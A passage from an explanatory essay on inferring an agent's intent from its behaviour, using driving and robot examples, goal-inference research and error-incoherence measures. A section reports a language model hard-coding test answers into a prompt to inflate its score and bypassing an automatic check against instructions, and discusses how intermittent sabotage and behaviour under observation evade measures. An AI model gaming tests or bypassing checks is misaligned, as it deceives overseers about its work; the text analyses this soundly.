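A clever algorithm need not try every tree, but the problem remains hard. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that, for POMDPs with no more steps than states, deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected reward is *PSPACE-complete*. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no faster ones exist, although nobody has proved it. For an ordinary MDP, the same question can be answered in polynomial time.

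Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes *undecidable*. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no program can correctly decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability.

These results concern the worst case. Many individual POMDPs are easy to solve, and approximate methods often find good policies. But the results apply to judges as well as agents, because a judge needs the highest collision probability among policies that use only the agent's own information, which is the quantity these results concern. A judge will often have to use the most dangerous policy a search program can find, and the program may miss a worse one. Suppose the safest policy has a collision probability of 0.05, the car's has 0.5 and the most dangerous has 0.95. The quotient is 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5,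 which doesn't support a verdict. If the most dangerous policy the search finds has a collision probability of only 0.65, the quotient is 0.45 ÷ 0.6 = 0.75, which is enough for evidence of intent.

### Time, horizon and training

Computation can run out at different points, and a judge who can rerun the agent has some chance of finding out where.

| Shortfall | What happens if the agent gets more time for the decision | Typical pattern of errors |
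|---|---|---|
| Too little time | It chooses better | More errors in complicated or hurried situations |
| Too short a planning horizon | Nothing, unless it uses the time to look further ahead | The same error whenever the consequences lie beyond the horizon |
| A learned policy that never converged | Nothing, because the missing computation belonged to training | Errors in situations that were rare in training |

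A short planning horizon is the most misleading of these limits because it produces orderly, repeatable behaviour. The agent takes a series of steps that each look sensible but lead to an outcome that serves none of its goals. An agent that runs out of time, by contrast, tends to look hasty or confused.

### The softmax rule

Researchers who infer goals from conduct usually allow for imperfect choices with the *softmax rule*, also called the Boltzmann model. It makes better actions more probable but gives every action some chance. For an agent with goal g in state s, the probability of action a is

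P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

Q_g(s, a) is the value, for goal g, of taking action a and acting as well as possible afterwards. The sum runs over all available actions. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best action.

Suppose a car reaches a fork where the left road leads to a school and the right road to a warehouse. For either destination, the wrong road is worse by 1 unit. The car turns left. A car heading for the school would do this with probability e^β ÷ (e^β + 1), and a car heading for the warehouse with probability 1 ÷ (e^β + 1). The likelihood ratio in favour of the school is therefore e^β. After five such choices, if the errors are independent, it is e^(5β).

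| β | Chance of taking the better road | Likelihood ratio after one choice | After five choices | Probability of the school, if it was 1 in 10,000 beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 | 12 | 0.12% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 20 | 3.3 million | 99.7% |

The same five turns make the school either very unlikely or almost certain to be the aim, depending on the value of β, which the judge had to supply. An expert who reports that the conduct "strongly indicates" an aim should therefore state the β used in the calculation and how the result changes with other values.

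A judge can estimate β from choices the agent made when its goal was known. If the agent chose the better of two roads 95% of the time when they differed in value by 1 unit, β is ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.9. The estimate depends on the unit of value, since halving all the values has the same effect as halving β. It is useful only if the agent is about as reliable in the disputed situation as in the ones used for the estimate. A planner with a fixed flaw may also repeat its error at every similar fork, and later turns then add little evidence about its goal.

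### A dead end three steps away

Even a well-estimated β cannot represent a short horizon. A hospital robot with a complete and correct map has to take a meal to a ward. One corridor leads straight towards the ward but ends after three steps at a wall, where there is a drug cupboard. The only route to the ward starts in the opposite direction.

The robot's planner considers only the squares it can reach within two steps, and heads for the one with the shortest straight-line distance to the ward. At the start, that square is in the corridor, so the robot drives down it until it reaches the wall. It stops there, in front of the drugs, because every other square within two steps is further from the ward.

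Suppose a judge uses a softmax model that assumes the robot has full foresight. A robot whose goal is the ward loses 2 units with every step down the corridor, one for the step and one for the step back. A robot whose goal is the cupboard would lose the same by going the other way. With β = 1, each step favours the cupboard by e², or 7.4 to 1, and the three steps together favour it by e⁶, or 403 to 1. The judge concludes that the robot was after the drugs. A judge who knew about the two-step limit would expect the same conduct from a robot with either goal, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the drive down the corridor would be no evidence of the robot's goal.

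Lowering β is a poor remedy because it weakens the evidence from correct steps as well as from misleading ones. At β = 0.1, the three steps favour the cupboard by only 1.8 to 1, but ten steps along the correct route to the ward would favour the ward by only 7.4 to 1, compared with 485 million to 1 at β = 1.

Softmax assigns a low probability to an error that loses a lot of reward, regardless of how hard the error was to avoid. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) illustrate this in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* with an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star when both are easy to find, and to the blue one when finding the orange star takes a harder search. The best route in the second case is no longer than in the first, so softmax predicts the same choice in both. A judge who relies on softmax will think the agent's preference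 has changed.

### Inferring goals from limited planners

A judge can avoid these errors by building the computational limit into a model of the agent's planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes an agent that searches through a limited, randomly varying number of states, then follows a partial plan towards the most promising state it found. The agent plans again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

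One program for inferring goals keeps several hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the program gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move and less to the others. It extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, so it doesn't have to work out a complete solution for every possible goal.

One test uses a maze with locked doors, three coloured gems and single-use keys. In one run, the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. It uses its first key on the nearest door instead of collecting the two keys it needs, and can no longer reach the gem. The program still identifies the blue gem as the agent's goal. Some earlier methods assume that an agent's goal is always achievable, so they cannot explain a plan that has made the goal unreachable.

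The researchers also compared the program's guesses with those of eight people who watched ten runs, six of which were inefficient or failed. The program's guesses correlated at 0.89 with the people's average, compared with 0.51 for a method based on softmax. In one run, the agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed. The people and the program then switched to the right gem, but the softmax method stayed with the wrong one, because softmax gives a fairly high probability to an agent simply undoing its last few moves.

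The accuracy results are more mixed. The softmax method needs a policy for every possible goal before it can start, and in most of the tasks it could not compute these policies properly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore added a version that was given the states the agents would visit, which is an unrealistic advantage. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three quarters of a run.

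| Task | Limited planner, early | Softmax with advance knowledge, early | Limited planner, late | Softmax with advance knowledge, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 53% | 42% | 67% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74% | 44% | 74% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks (5 goals) | 78% | 73% | 91% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers (20 goals) | 65% | 94% | 87% | 100% |

The limited-planner model was ahead early in three of the four tasks but behind later in all four. Its main advantages were that it reached good guesses sooner and could run on an ordinary computer. In the maze it took 0.86 seconds per step, while softmax without advance knowledge took 154 seconds. A judge also has bounded computation, so a method that needs the perfect policy for every goal may be unusable even where its assumptions are fair.

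The imperfect runs in this comparison came from the same kind of planner that the program assumes, which makes the program's task easier. When people were in control, late in the run the program identified the goal 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks. Accuracy dropped to 43% when the block-moving agents estimated their distance from the goal by a cruder rule than the program assumes.

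Jacob and colleagues infer how much the agent computes as well as what it wants. Their *latent inference budget* is the number of rounds of planning an agent carries out before it acts. The method works with *anytime algorithms*, which improve an answer round by round and can stop after any of them. Running such an algorithm up to the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller ones, so a judge can test every budget in a single run.

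They tested this on simulated agents in mazes with five exits. The agents planned 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the researchers used the method to infer both these depths and how much the agents valued each exit. It recovered the depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for softmax. The softmax fit showed no significant difference between an agent that looked one step ahead and one that looked twenty. The researchers attribute their method's wrong predictions to errors in the estimated values of the exits. So even on data generated by the model being fitted, the method was better at identifying the agents' limits than their goals, which are what someone judging intent needs to know.

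The gain in prediction almost disappeared with human data. In a game in which one player describes a colour for another to pick out, the two approaches differed by less than a percentage point. In chess, the inferred budgets predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.6 to 43.8% for a rival method that adjusts how the player explores. The budgets rose, as one would expect, with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. Because everyone in these chess games wanted to win, the experiment tested only whether the method could measure a limit when the goal was known. A judge could still use it to measure an agent's planning depth on tasks with a known goal, then apply that figure to the disputed case. The judge has to assume something about how the agent plans, because nobody can infer both an agent's goal and its way of pursuing it from conduct alone.

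### Errors that vary from run to run

A language model usually has no search depth to measure. But a judge can give it the same task many times and check whether it fails in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turn this into a measurement. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. At 0 the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1 its errors have no consistent direction.

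The researchers used several versions of this formula. The one based on squared error is easy to work out by hand. Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and a model answers it 30 times. Each answer is a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so a wrong answer has a squared error of 2.

| Answers in 30 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
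| B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A 15 times, B 15 times | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A 27 times, B 3 times | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| A 27 times, B, C and D once each | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

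To check whether longer reasoning was simply a sign of harder questions, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half was more incoherent but about equally accurate. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts, and larger reasoning budgets generally reduced error-incoherence slightly.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, as if they learned the goal sooner than how to pursue it reliably. From these results, the researchers predict that capable AI systems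 will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

The critics accept the correlation with length more readily than the conclusions. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that incoherence is measured as a share of the error, which can be large even when the error is tiny, so a highly capable and dangerous system could count as "incoherent". He also argues that coherence stayed the same or rose with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post and amended it, but defended the paper on the grounds that two of three experimental settings show a robust link between intelligence and incoherence. However, those two settings are the small imitation networks and a survey in which people ranked animals,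 organisations and AI models by impression, so they give weak support to a claim about large language models.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* criticizes the comparison between shorter and longer answers to the same question. It argues that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the options look defensible than a short one can, in any model. The extra scatter in longer answers may then be a property of the questions. This weakens the study as a theory of how models fail, but it matters less to a judge, who mainly wants to know whether a failure has a consistent target.

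The measure has two flaws for that purpose. First, it can give almost the same score whether a model's wrong answers are all identical, as in the third row of the table, or scattered. Second, it counts a repeated error mostly as variance when the error is infrequent. If the same error turns up in a fraction p of the runs and the other answers are correct, the squared-error version always gives 1 − p. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted. That holds if it does so in most runs of a task, but a model that sabotaged one run in ten would score 0.9.

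The other flaw is that consistent errors need not come from a wrong aim. The hospital robot drives to the drug cupboard in every run, so its error-incoherence is 0, even though it was trying to reach the ward. RobertM similarly distinguishes bias due to a lack of ability from bias due to a propensity. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found the distinction confusing, but judging intent depends on it. Rerunning an agent can show that it does not reliably steer towards a harmful result. If the result recurs every time, the judge still has to find out whether the agent was aiming for it or lacked the ability to avoid it.

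### Kimi K2 Thinking and the hard-coded answers

Sometimes the missing computation is a single question that the agent did not consider. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi had to improve a prompt so that an older model, GPT-3.5, would solve mathematical problems better in general. It received practice problems for checking its progress. Kimi often *hard-coded* the answers to these problems, meaning that it wrote them into the prompt. This raises the score on the practice problems but does not help GPT-3.5 solve other problems.

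Kimi stopped hard-coding when the test software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so. The essay concludes that the original behaviour, which looks like deliberate cheating, was poor judgement.

On that reading, Kimi had all the information it needed, since the task was to improve general ability, but did not work out that its edits defeated that purpose until it had to answer the question. This can happen because a language model, unlike an ideal reasoner, does not automatically draw every conclusion that follows from what it has read. The essay counts a harmful action as a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and as misalignment if it knowingly went against the user's intent.

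The result also fits a model that knew it was cheating. A model asked to report on hard-coding after every turn can infer that somebody objects to hard-coding and may be checking. If it had been cheating knowingly, it would then have good reason to stop. If knowing and unknowing models would both almost certainly stop, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the experiment hardly separates them. The essay warns that changing one feature of a test can accidentally change another. Aditya and Gerson's *Why did my model do that* likewise says that the main difficulty with such experiments is telling what a change to the prompt really changes.

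A third explanation is that hard-coding is less work. *Model Incrimination*, a study of several such cases, finds that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because of a disposition towards less effort. In one case, the model had to get a change past an automatic check that was failing because of errors already in the code. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, against its instructions, and did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix. A model with this disposition might hard-code answers because it is easy, and stop when it has to explain what it did.

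Changing the question would help to separate these explanations. If Kimi also stopped hard-coding when it had to write a note after each turn about something unrelated, such as the clarity of its prompt, the pause for thought would have caused the change, and poor judgement would be the better explanation. If it stopped only when the note mentioned hard-coding, it might have needed the reminder or been reacting to the check. To distinguish these two possibilities, the researchers could put the same reminder in a passage of reasoning that the model had reason to think nobody would read. A model that had overlooked the problem should still stop, while one that was reacting to being watched should go back to hard-coding.

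Kimi's notes would be weaker evidence than its behaviour. Aditya and Gerson found that the reasons a later version, Kimi K2.5, gave most often for an action were not the ones whose removal changed its behaviour most. Poor judgement is a reasonable explanation of the hard-coding on the published evidence, but the essay reports no rates for either condition and no control with a neutral question. The evidence that a simple repair works is clearer than the evidence for why the model needed it.

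## Abstraction

Designers often make planning tractable by giving the agent a simplified model of the world. An *abstraction* is a function φ that maps the full set of states S to a smaller set S_A, treating several states as one. The agent takes the same action in any two states with the same φ(s). If a car's model includes the road ahead but not the condition of its surface, a dry road and an icy one are the same state, and the car brakes at the same distance on both.

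An abstraction discards information that the agent has received, whereas under partial observability the agent never receives it. Suppose a car's wheel sensors register slipping on ice, but its planner's model has no variable for slipping. An investigator can discover this by comparing the raw sensor data and the planner's input on dry and icy roads. If the sensor data differ but the planner's input does not, a better sensor wouldn't have helped, and the engineers need to add a variable to the model.

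### Dry and icy roads

Suppose the roads in a town are dry 70% of the time and icy 30% of the time. A car approaching a pedestrian can brake early, brake late or accelerate. Merging the two surfaces replaces each action's two collision probabilities with their weighted average. For late braking, the probability is 0.05 on dry roads and 0.60 on icy roads, so the average is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.215.

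| | Dry | Icy | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision probability, early braking | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.044 |
| Collision probability, late braking | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.215 |
| Collision probability, accelerating | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.830 |
| Scope of agency | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.786 |
| Intention quotient of late braking | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.22 |

The car brakes late on an icy road and hits the pedestrian. Its quotient on ice is (0.60 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.63, which is inconclusive by the case study's thresholds. When the road surfaces are merged, the quotient is 0.22, which counts as evidence against intent.

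The figure the judge should use depends on who merged the surfaces. If the car's planner merges them, it can't follow a policy of braking early only on ice, so 0.22 is the fairer figure for judging the car's aim. The judge leaves out such policies for the same reason it leaves out policies that require seeing through trucks. But the planner's designers could have used the wheel sensors, so the extra risk on ice counts when judging the designers.

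If the planner distinguishes dry roads from icy ones and only the judge merges them, 0.22 is wrong. A car that brakes early on dry roads and accelerates on ice has a quotient of 1 on ice. In the merged model, its collision probability is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.284 and its quotient is 0.31. The judge therefore reaches no verdict, even though the car always takes the most dangerous action on ice.

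The merged figure also depends on how common ice is. If roads are icy more than about 35% of the time, the quotient of late braking rises above 0.25 and the evidence against intent disappears. Two judges who use weather records from different months could therefore disagree about the same car.

### Which states an agent can merge without loss

An agent can merge some states and still act as well as before. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, defined five kinds of abstraction by what the merged states must have in common. The same researchers summarise the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*:

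| Kind | What merged states must share | Is the best policy in the merged model also best in the full one? |
|---|---|---|
| φ_model | Rewards, and the probabilities of moving into each group of merged states | Yes |
| φ_Qπ | The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| φ_Q* | The value of every action if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards | Yes |
| φ_a* | The best action and its value | Yes |
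| φ_π* | The best action | Not always |

The last kind, φ_π*, can fail because an earlier decision may depend on how good each state is. A car that only wants to avoid pedestrians brakes early on both dry and icy roads, so φ_π* allows it to merge the two. Suppose it then reaches a fork where the left road is dry and the right road is icy and slightly shorter. In its model both roads carry a collision risk of 0.044, so it takes the shorter one. The true risk is 0.02 on the dry road and 0.10 on the icy one. A judge who knows this will think the car accepted five times the risk to save a few seconds.

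Walsh and colleagues compare three of these kinds of abstraction in a small grid world whose states have a colour, a counter and two coordinates. With φ_Q* the agent had to keep the colour and both coordinates. With φ_a* it needed only the coordinates, because the colour affected only the cost of an action that the best policy never used. With φ_π* it kept a single coordinate, and standard planning then produced a worse policy.

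A judge can't drop the unused actions so easily, because the intention quotient depends on what they would have led to. A model that keeps only the best action and its value may merge states in which the other actions lead to different outcomes. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) addresses a similar problem, estimating how well one policy would perform from another policy's data, and introduces separate conditions for which details are irrelevant to that task. The safe rule for a judge is to merge two states only if, under the agent's policy and each policy in the comparison set, the probability of collision is the same in both states.

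### How much an approximate abstraction can lose

Real situations are rarely identical, so designers usually merge states that are merely similar. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, calculated how much an agent can lose by this. Suppose that, for each action, the values in any two merged states differ by at most ε, assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. Then

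V*(s) − V_φ(s) ≤ 2ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

V*(s) is the expected total reward from state s under the best policy, and V_φ(s) is the expected total reward from s under the policy computed in the merged model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the *discount factor* γ, which is below 1, sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay.

If ε is 0, the agent loses nothing, but the guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. With γ = 0.95, no policy can collect more than 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20. An ε of 0.001 limits the loss to 0.8, and an ε of 0.01 limits it to 8. When ε is 0.025 or more, the limit is 20 or more, so it guarantees nothing.

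Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound, but they can also rise suddenly as ε grows. Abel and colleagues tested this kind of merging in five small simulated worlds with γ = 0.95. Performance declined smoothly in a world with random transitions between 100 states, but in a world where a taxi had to deliver passengers, it held until ε reached about 0.025 and then fell sharply. The researchers explain that the taxi can't earn any reward once a merge removes a fact it needs to complete the delivery. A judge who watched the taxi then might well conclude that it had no interest in delivering passengers, although its objective had not changed.

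### No loss to the agent, harm to someone else

All these guarantees concern the agent's own reward. Suppose the car's objective covers punctuality and comfort but gives no weight to pedestrians. On either surface, it values early braking at 0.8, late braking at 0.9 and accelerating at 0.7. Merging dry and icy roads then has an ε of 0 and doesn't reduce the car's reward. Even φ_model, the strictest of the five kinds, allows the merge, provided that a collision doesn't change later rewards. Yet the merge combines a collision probability of 0.05 with one of 0.60. Engineers who test only whether the car still meets its objective will not detect this problem.

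The omission of ice is evidence of what the designers considered relevant to the objective, but it is weak evidence of the car's aim. A car whose only aim was to hit the pedestrian would accelerate with or without ice, and one whose only aim was to avoid the pedestrian would brake early in both cases. Information about the ice would not change what either car does in this decision, or what the car that aims only for punctuality and comfort does. If designers with any of these objectives would be equally likely to leave ice out, the likelihood ratio is 1.

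A car that gives weight to pedestrians can also brake late on ice. Suppose it counts a collision as a loss of 1 and the delay from braking early as a loss of 0.05. Its engineers collected their data in a warm region where ice covered the roads on 2% of days. In the merged model, which does not tell the surfaces apart, late braking adds only 0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.039 to the collision risk, so the car brakes late everywhere. With the town's correct figure of 30%, the same model would put the added risk at 0.171, and the car would brake early everywhere. The mistake came from combining a coarse model with an incorrect frequency of ice.

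Every designer has to leave things out. Adding a single yes-or-no variable to the simulated street would double its 120,000 states, and adding ten would produce about 123 million. Uber's designers made a choice of this sort when they set the categories into which the test car sorted objects before the Tempe crash. An investigator should therefore check design documents and test plans for the reasons behind an omission. Sometimes nobody decided whether to include the particular detail. In experiments, Abel and colleagues had a program take states in random order and merge any whose values were close enough. The result of such merging depends on the objective and the value of ε that the designers chose, and they may never have thought about ice.

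Some omissions from an agent's model are evidence about its aims. If a car's model doesn't represent pedestrians, and the car's behaviour doesn't change when one appears, the car can hardly be trying to hit them. It may still be badly designed, and dangerous because of this omission.

### What people leave out of their plans

People also plan with simplified representations, even when everything they need is in plain view. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose a *construal*, a selection of the causes and effects in a situation, by weighing its usefulness against its complexity. The value of a construal c is

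VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan in the simplified situation, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real one, and |c| is the number of causes and effects the person has to keep in mind. Someone moving a coffee table across a living room might think about the table but forget the couch, and walk into the couch. Remembering the couch is worth the effort only if it improves the plan enough.

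The researchers tested this with mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Participants saw the whole maze, including seven blue obstacles, and moved a dot to a goal. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The main analysis of the first experiment covered 161 people and 12 mazes. People generally reported being more aware of the obstacles that the model predicted a good planner would include than of the others.

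Awareness ratings depend on people's memory of their own thoughts, so the researchers also used a stricter test. They designed mazes with obstacles that mattered to the choice of route but lay far from the best path, and hid all the obstacles once the participant began to move. Afterwards, the 78 participants had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence.

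Two control groups helped rule out other explanations. One group looked at the same patterns while doing an unrelated task, and the other followed a trail along a route that an earlier participant had chosen. The model still helped explain the planners' answers after the researchers accounted for what these groups remembered. In another version, participants had to uncover obstacles by moving the mouse over them, and the model predicted which ones they uncovered and how long they looked. The researchers also compared the model with ten other predictors, such as how close an obstacle was to the path. Removing the model from the combined analysis caused the largest or second-largest loss of accuracy on all nine measures.

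Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good construal without first considering every possible one. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people build the construal as they go. In their model, a mental simulation guides where a person looks next, and the person adds an object to the construal only when looking shows that it matters to the simulation. The model makes useful predictions while storing few of the objects in the scene.

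These findings weaken a common argument about intent, that someone must have considered something because it was right in front of them. But they don't show how people treat things that matter only to others, because only the participant's own progress was at stake in the mazes. A driver who overlooks a pedestrian because the pedestrian doesn't affect the route may be planning efficiently in the study's sense and still be at fault.

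### The judge's description

The judge's model also merges states, as the simulated street does by using whole-metre positions. In a study of automated parking, Cano Córdoba validated the discrete model of the car separately.

When a model rounds distances, the step size can change the evidence a judge sees. Suppose the steps are one metre, and a car about to pass a pedestrian at a distance of 1.4 metres steers 0.3 metres closer. Both 1.4 and 1.1 round to 1, so the model shows the car driving straight ahead, and the judge loses evidence that could have distinguished a harmful aim from indifference. Rounding can also turn a wobble from 1.51 to 1.49 metres into a one-metre swerve.

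In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) make the judge's choice of description an explicit step in a method that needs no access to the agent's program. The judge chooses a *discretiser*, a set of statements such as "the agent is holding soup". Which of these statements are true at an observed moment defines the state at that moment. A *policy graph* then records, for each state, how often each action and each next state followed it.

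The judge proposes *desires*, each consisting of a set of states and an action, such as handing over soup at the counter. The intention value I_d(s) is the probability, according to the graph, that an agent in state s will go on to fulfil desire d. The judge attributes the intention only if this value reaches a *commitment threshold* C. Raising C makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more of the conduct unexplained. Suppose an agent spends 10% of its time in states with an intention value of 0.95, 20% in states with 0.6 and 70% in states with 0.2:

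| Commitment threshold | Share of time with an attributed intention | Chance that the agent fulfils it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 36% |

The researchers applied the method to agents that cook together in the video game Overcooked, with graphs based on 1,500 episodes. In one kitchen, with C at 0.5, they could attribute an intention to one agent 77% of the time, and the expected chance of fulfilment was 91%. In another kitchen, they could explain the soup-delivering agents only about 15% of the time. An agent that acted at random also had a high fulfilment rate, but only in rare states from which random actions would probably lead to the result.

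The random agent shows a weakness in using the method to judge harm. An intention value is the probability of the outcome under the agent's policy, and it isn't compared with what other policies would have done. A car already sliding towards a pedestrian would therefore have a high value for the collision whatever its driver wanted. The value also depends on how the situation is described. For late braking, it is 0.60 if the description specifies ice and 0.215 if it merges the surfaces, so with a threshold of 0.5 the method attributes an intention to collide only under the first description.

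Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use a traffic light to show that a bad merge of states can score well on a standard measure. Their agent always goes up on green, always goes left on yellow and never goes up on red. The light is green only 5% of the time and yellow 50%. If the judge treats green and yellow as the same state, the agent appears to go up only 9% of the time in that state (5 ÷ 55), although it always goes up on green. This merge scores better than one that keeps green separate when the measure is the average uncertainty about the agent's next action. Green is so rare that losing it hardly affects the average, and dangerous situations are often rare too.

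A better check is to build a copy of the agent that acts only on the judge's description. In one kitchen, a trained agent and its partner scored 108 points on average. When a copy replaced the agent, the average fell to zero, even when the description included what the partner was holding. The loss disappeared once the description also included the direction in which the partner stood. The intention figures for that kitchen hardly differed between descriptions, so the judge could not have used them to notice the missing fact. But a copy that performs well shows only that the description contains what the agent needs for its task, so a copy of the punctual car would perform just as well without information about ice.

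### Refining until the verdict settles

A judge can test a verdict by splitting merged states and recalculating. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recommend looking first at stretches where the agent shows no recognisable intention or fails to carry one out, because the description may have merged states that the agent treats differently.

Suppose further records distinguish frost from black ice, and the car in the crash on ice was on black ice. On black ice, the probability of a collision is 0.12 for early braking, 0.64 for late braking and 0.92 for accelerating. Daylight makes no difference.

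| Description of the road | Quotient of late braking in the crash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of road | 0.22 | Evidence of non-intent |
| Dry or icy | 0.63 | No verdict |
| Dry, frosty or black ice | 0.65 | No verdict |
| The same, in daylight or darkness | 0.65 | No verdict |

The first result depended on the description, while the later ones agree. That agreement is reassuring only if the splits could have changed the verdict. Dividing roads by the colour of the nearest house would also produce agreement, so the judge should start with details that plausibly affect the risk, especially those the agent's sensors recorded.

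If the planner treated all surfaces as the same, the figure for the car's aim stays at 0.22 no matter how much detail the judge uses to describe the ice. Reporting 0.22 alongside the refined figure shows how much the verdict depends on the planner's abstraction.

Refining the description also leaves fewer records for each estimate. An estimate of 0.60 from 100 recorded approaches has a standard error of about 0.05. Adding five yes-or-no details would divide those records into 32 groups of about three each, and the standard error in each group would rise to about 0.28. A verdict that changes at that stage may have changed by chance. The judge then has to gather more records, run more simulations, or accept a coarser description and state which distinctions it leaves out.

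## Inaccurate models of other agents

An agent that shares the world with others has to predict what they will do. Unlike a patch of ice, a pedestrian may speed up, stop or turn back, sometimes because of what a car does. A wrong prediction can send the car straight at someone it is trying to avoid.

### Three ways to model another agent

The simplest model treats other agents as random parts of the environment. For example, designers count how often pedestrians in a given position keep walking and use that frequency to set the transition probabilities.

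A richer model treats the other agent as a planner with goals. If P(g) is the probability that a pedestrian has goal g, the probability that she takes action b in state s is

P(b | s) = Σ P(g) P(b | s, g)

where the sum runs over her possible goals. Suppose a woman halfway across a road is heading for the far pavement with probability 0.9 and for a bus stop behind her with probability 0.1. She walks on with probability 0.98 if she wants the pavement and 0.05 if she wants the bus stop. The car should expect her to walk on with probability 0.882 + 0.005, or about 0.89. If she then looks back at the bus stop, the car can raise the probability of that goal and change its prediction. This model fails when her real goal is missing from the list.

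In the most elaborate model, the other agent also has a model of you. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) set this out in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* as the *interactive POMDP*. Agent i no longer has beliefs about the physical state alone, but about pairs:

IS = S × M

S is the set of physical states and M is the set of possible models of the other agent j, which can include j's beliefs about agent i. After each step, i infers what j probably did and observed, and therefore what j now believes. This nesting of beliefs could continue forever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop it at a fixed level. An agent at the lowest level treats all other agents as noise in the environment.

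Economists use a similar idea, *level-k reasoning*, to describe people. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33, and a level-2 player expects 33 and picks 22. Nagel (1995) reported in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* that many people's first choices were near 33 or 22.

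An agent's level can affect its behaviour more than its aim does. Suppose two cars approach a gap wide enough for only one, and both aim to avoid a collision.

| Level | What the car expects the other to do | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no prediction | Drives on |
| 1 | Drive on | Waits |
| 2 | Wait | Drives on |
| 3 | Drive on | Waits |

If two level-2 cars meet, both drive on and collide. A judge might think each was trying to force the other to give way, when each had underestimated the other's reasoning by one step. Reasoning further doesn't necessarily help, since a level-2 car also hits a level-0 car, for which a level-1 car would have waited.

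### When other agents can count as random events

Cano Córdoba and colleagues use the simplest of these models, and their argument that other people may count as random events requires only accurate transition probabilities. If a pedestrian's choice depends only on the current state, they are exactly right. Let π_p(b | s) be the probability that she does b in state s. Then

T(s, a, s′) = Σ π_p(b | s) T(s, a, b, s′)

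The term T(s, a, b, s′) is the probability of reaching s′ from s when the car does a and she does b. Summing over her possible actions gives an ordinary MDP, and the car's best policy is the same whether she chooses her actions deliberately or at random.

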